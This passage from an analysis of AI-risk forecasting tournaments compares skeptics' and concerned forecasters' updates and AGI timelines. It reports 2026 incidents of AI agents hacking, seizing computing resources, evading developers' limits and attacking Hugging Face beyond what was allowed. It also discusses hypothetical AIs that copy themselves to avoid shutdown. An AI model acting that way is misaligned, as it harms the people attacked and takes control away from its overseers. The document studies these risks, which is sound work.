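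The incidents come closest to the question about developers disabling an AI system. FRI's list of power-seeking behaviors included hacking, taking control of computing resources and getting around developers' attempts to limit a system, if the AI did them autonomously. Several of the 2026 incidents seem to fit that part of the definition. But the question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, and its wording doesn't settle whether containing a group of agents would count if the company keeps the model they run on.

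If it did count, it would favor the concerned group's view of how AI behaves. That group gave the event a 30% chance and the skeptics gave it 5%, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favor the concerned group by six to one on that point. It would do little to settle the argument about catastrophe, because the median skeptic's forecast would rise to 0.2% and the median forecast in the concerned group would be 30%, which is 150 times as high.

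Blake had discussed a similar case with FRI's moderators in April 2023. One moderator asked about an AI that stole money from bank accounts to buy computing power. Another asked about an AI that was told to do something harmless, such as booking a restaurant table, but tried to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Blake said seeing this would be only somewhat useful, because he already found such behavior plausible and a limited incident might reduce the risk by raising an alarm. Real physical harm would change his view slightly, and harm that continued or grew would change it more.

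Blake also said he would give a much lower probability to AI doing such things "unprompted, in the wild" than to evaluators reporting that it could. The attack on Hugging Face falls between the two, because the agents were in a test that called for hacking but attacked a real company and cooperated in a way their developer hadn't allowed. If a skeptic finds this less surprising now than they would have in 2023, the reason shouldn't be that it was expected.

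Gus predicted that more papers would show AI models seeking resources or self-preservation, and that people would respond by not trusting AI to act on its own. So far companies have done the opposite. The McKinsey survey found more large firms expanding their use of AI agents than a year earlier, and OpenAI paused some of its training only after its own agents had caused trouble. This is evidence against one of the mechanisms the skeptics relied on, although the survey was finished before the worst incidents became widely known, so it can't show how firms reacted to them.

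### Had the superforecasters heard the case?

The errors on AI progress strengthen an old complaint about the 2022 tournament. Scott Alexander argued that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little even for a smart person. Participants had complained that their teams argued little. One of them, Peter McCluskey, partly blamed himself, because he had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain why he thought the recent advances deserved more attention.

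By the end of the 2023 study, both groups could list the other's main arguments, which answered some of these complaints. Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six members of the concerned group were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not. Some people on each side still thought their opponents misunderstood them or had the facts wrong.

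Being able to list an argument is a low standard, because people can do it without seeing why anyone finds the argument convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer. The closing survey also can't show whether the skeptics gave the arguments the right weight, and Carlsmith thought most of the disagreement was about how to weigh them.

The selection of participants also limits the study. Anyone whom the 2022 arguments had persuaded to put the chance of AI extinction above 1% could not join the skeptics, so the study tested persuasion on people who had already heard some version of the case and not been convinced. The results can show that engagement doesn't always change minds, but they are weaker evidence of how superforecasters in general would respond to the same eight weeks.

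The skeptics' reasons for changing their forecasts suggest that discussion did have small effects:

- One raised part of an estimate after talking about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and try to avoid shutdown. The same person finished lower overall, at 2%, expecting regulation to slow open-source development.
- One saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upward. Realizing that the current number must then be too low, this person raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again, to 0.0001%.
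- One halved a forecast to 0.1% after answering questions based on Carlsmith's steps and getting a total about a hundred times lower. The original figure had been deliberately cautious.

The last two cases show that some forecasters were not firmly committed to their exact numbers. If a person can defend both 0.2% and 0.002%, the exact size of their forecast deserves little weight, but both figures are far below 20%.

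The two sides also trusted different people. If the median superforecaster's estimate rose to 5% or more, the median skeptic's would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change, while the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly update this way because they assume a trusted colleague who changes their mind must have learned something. This is reasonable, but it makes a group slow to react to evidence that only the other group finds impressive.

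*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a later paper in *Risk Analysis*, refers in its subtitle to the limits of adversarial collaboration. Those limits could mean that the skeptics understood the case for concern and had good reasons to reject it, or that debate is a weak tool for changing anyone's view of an event that neither side can observe.

### Newer forecasts

Superforecasters have changed their view of when advanced AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional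 in every mainly non-physical occupation.

If the superforecasters shared the 80% figure, they would give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2047. In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave it a 40% chance by 2070. The 23-year difference is large, but it is only a rough indication of how much superforecasters' views have changed, because the people and definitions differ. The superforecasters' date is now slightly earlier than the experts', whereas in 2022 they expected the Olympiad gold five years later than the experts did.

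The forecasts may still underestimate the pace of AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

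An earlier date for AGI doesn't necessarily mean a much higher chance of takeover. Suppose the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 rose in proportion to the years between AGI's arrival and 2100. Moving the arrival from 2070 to 2047 would increase those years from 30 to 53 and the forecast to about 0.7%. To reach the 5% that the skeptics said would change their minds, superforecasters would also have to become more pessimistic about what people could do once AGI existed.
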